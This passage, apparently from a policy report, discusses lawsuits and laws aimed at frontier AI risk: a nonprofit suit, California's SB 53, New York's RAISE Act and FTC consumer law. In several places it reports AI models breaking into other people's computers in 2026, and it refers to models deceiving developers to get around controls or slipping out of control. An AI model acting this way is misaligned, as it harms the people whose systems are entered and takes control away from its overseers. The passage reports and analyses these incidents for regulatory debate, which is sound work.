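- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
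- deploying models that could slip out of their developers' control

The nonprofits want a judge to block the development or deployment of more capable systems and to stop AI from autonomously researching them (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)). They also argue the companies have created a public nuisance, a harm to the public's health or use of property.

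Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the dangers of AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That could be enough, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

Winning will be harder. The nonprofits have good evidence for the claim about hacking, since the companies have admitted to some of the hacking. Their case against superintelligence relies more on the companies' warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's amended S-1, in which the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This shows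 that Anthropic takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that building superintelligence is illegal, and a judge may well leave such a large question to the legislature.

Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow down AI development.

### The frontier-AI laws in California and New York

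California and New York have laws written for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a similar plan | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices |
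| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | None unless an order requires them |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | Usually none |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The FTC |

The FTC would have to show that the Responsible Scaling Policy mattered to Anthropic's customers before it could call a false statement in the policy deceptive. California wouldn't have to show this under SB 53, which prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own safety plan, regardless of who reads them. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

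But the companies write their own safety plans and can revise them. Neither law requires a model to pass a government test before release. The penalties are also small for companies this large, given that Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

California's reporting rule also misses many of the incidents of 2026. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the break-ins, so the companies could argue they had nothing to report. Bonta's suit against OpenAI is based mainly on older unfair competition and nuisance laws, which don't have this gap.

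### Should consumer law regulate AI safety?

Supporters of using consumer law point out that it already exists. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, and state attorneys general are applying existing statutes rather than waiting for new ones (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Its broad wording also helps consumer law keep up with technology. Congress banned unfair and deceptive practices in 1938, and the FTC has since applied the ban to spyware and data breaches.

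One objection is that Congress never gave the FTC this job. In a September 2023 letter, a senator told Khan that she was planning to police AI aggressively with "no explicit statutory authorization" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). This is a poor argument against punishing a false advertisement for a chatbot, since Section 5 has no exception for AI. If the FTC tried to decide which models a company may build, the objection would be strong, because the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) before an agency makes decisions of such economic and political importance.

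Companies also complain that they can't tell in advance what "unfair" means. That complaint is reasonable when experts disagree about how to test a model, but not when a machine used for hacking practice is accidentally connected to the internet, because companies knew to prevent that without a detailed regulation.

The more serious weakness is timing, because the FTC normally acts after something has gone wrong and then spends a year or more on the case. This can work for harms that are limited and likely to recur. If an agent wrongly spends customers' money, the FTC can get an order that protects later customers, and other developers can learn from it. Acting afterward can't work for a disaster that kills millions of people, and the FTC would have trouble proving beforehand that such an injury was likely.

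Consumer law also focuses on what companies sell and what they say about it. The most dangerous model might be one that a company never releases or advertises. The FTC can act if such a model breaks into someone's computer, as several did in 2026. But a developer could build a model it can't control while keeping every promise to its customers and leaking no data.
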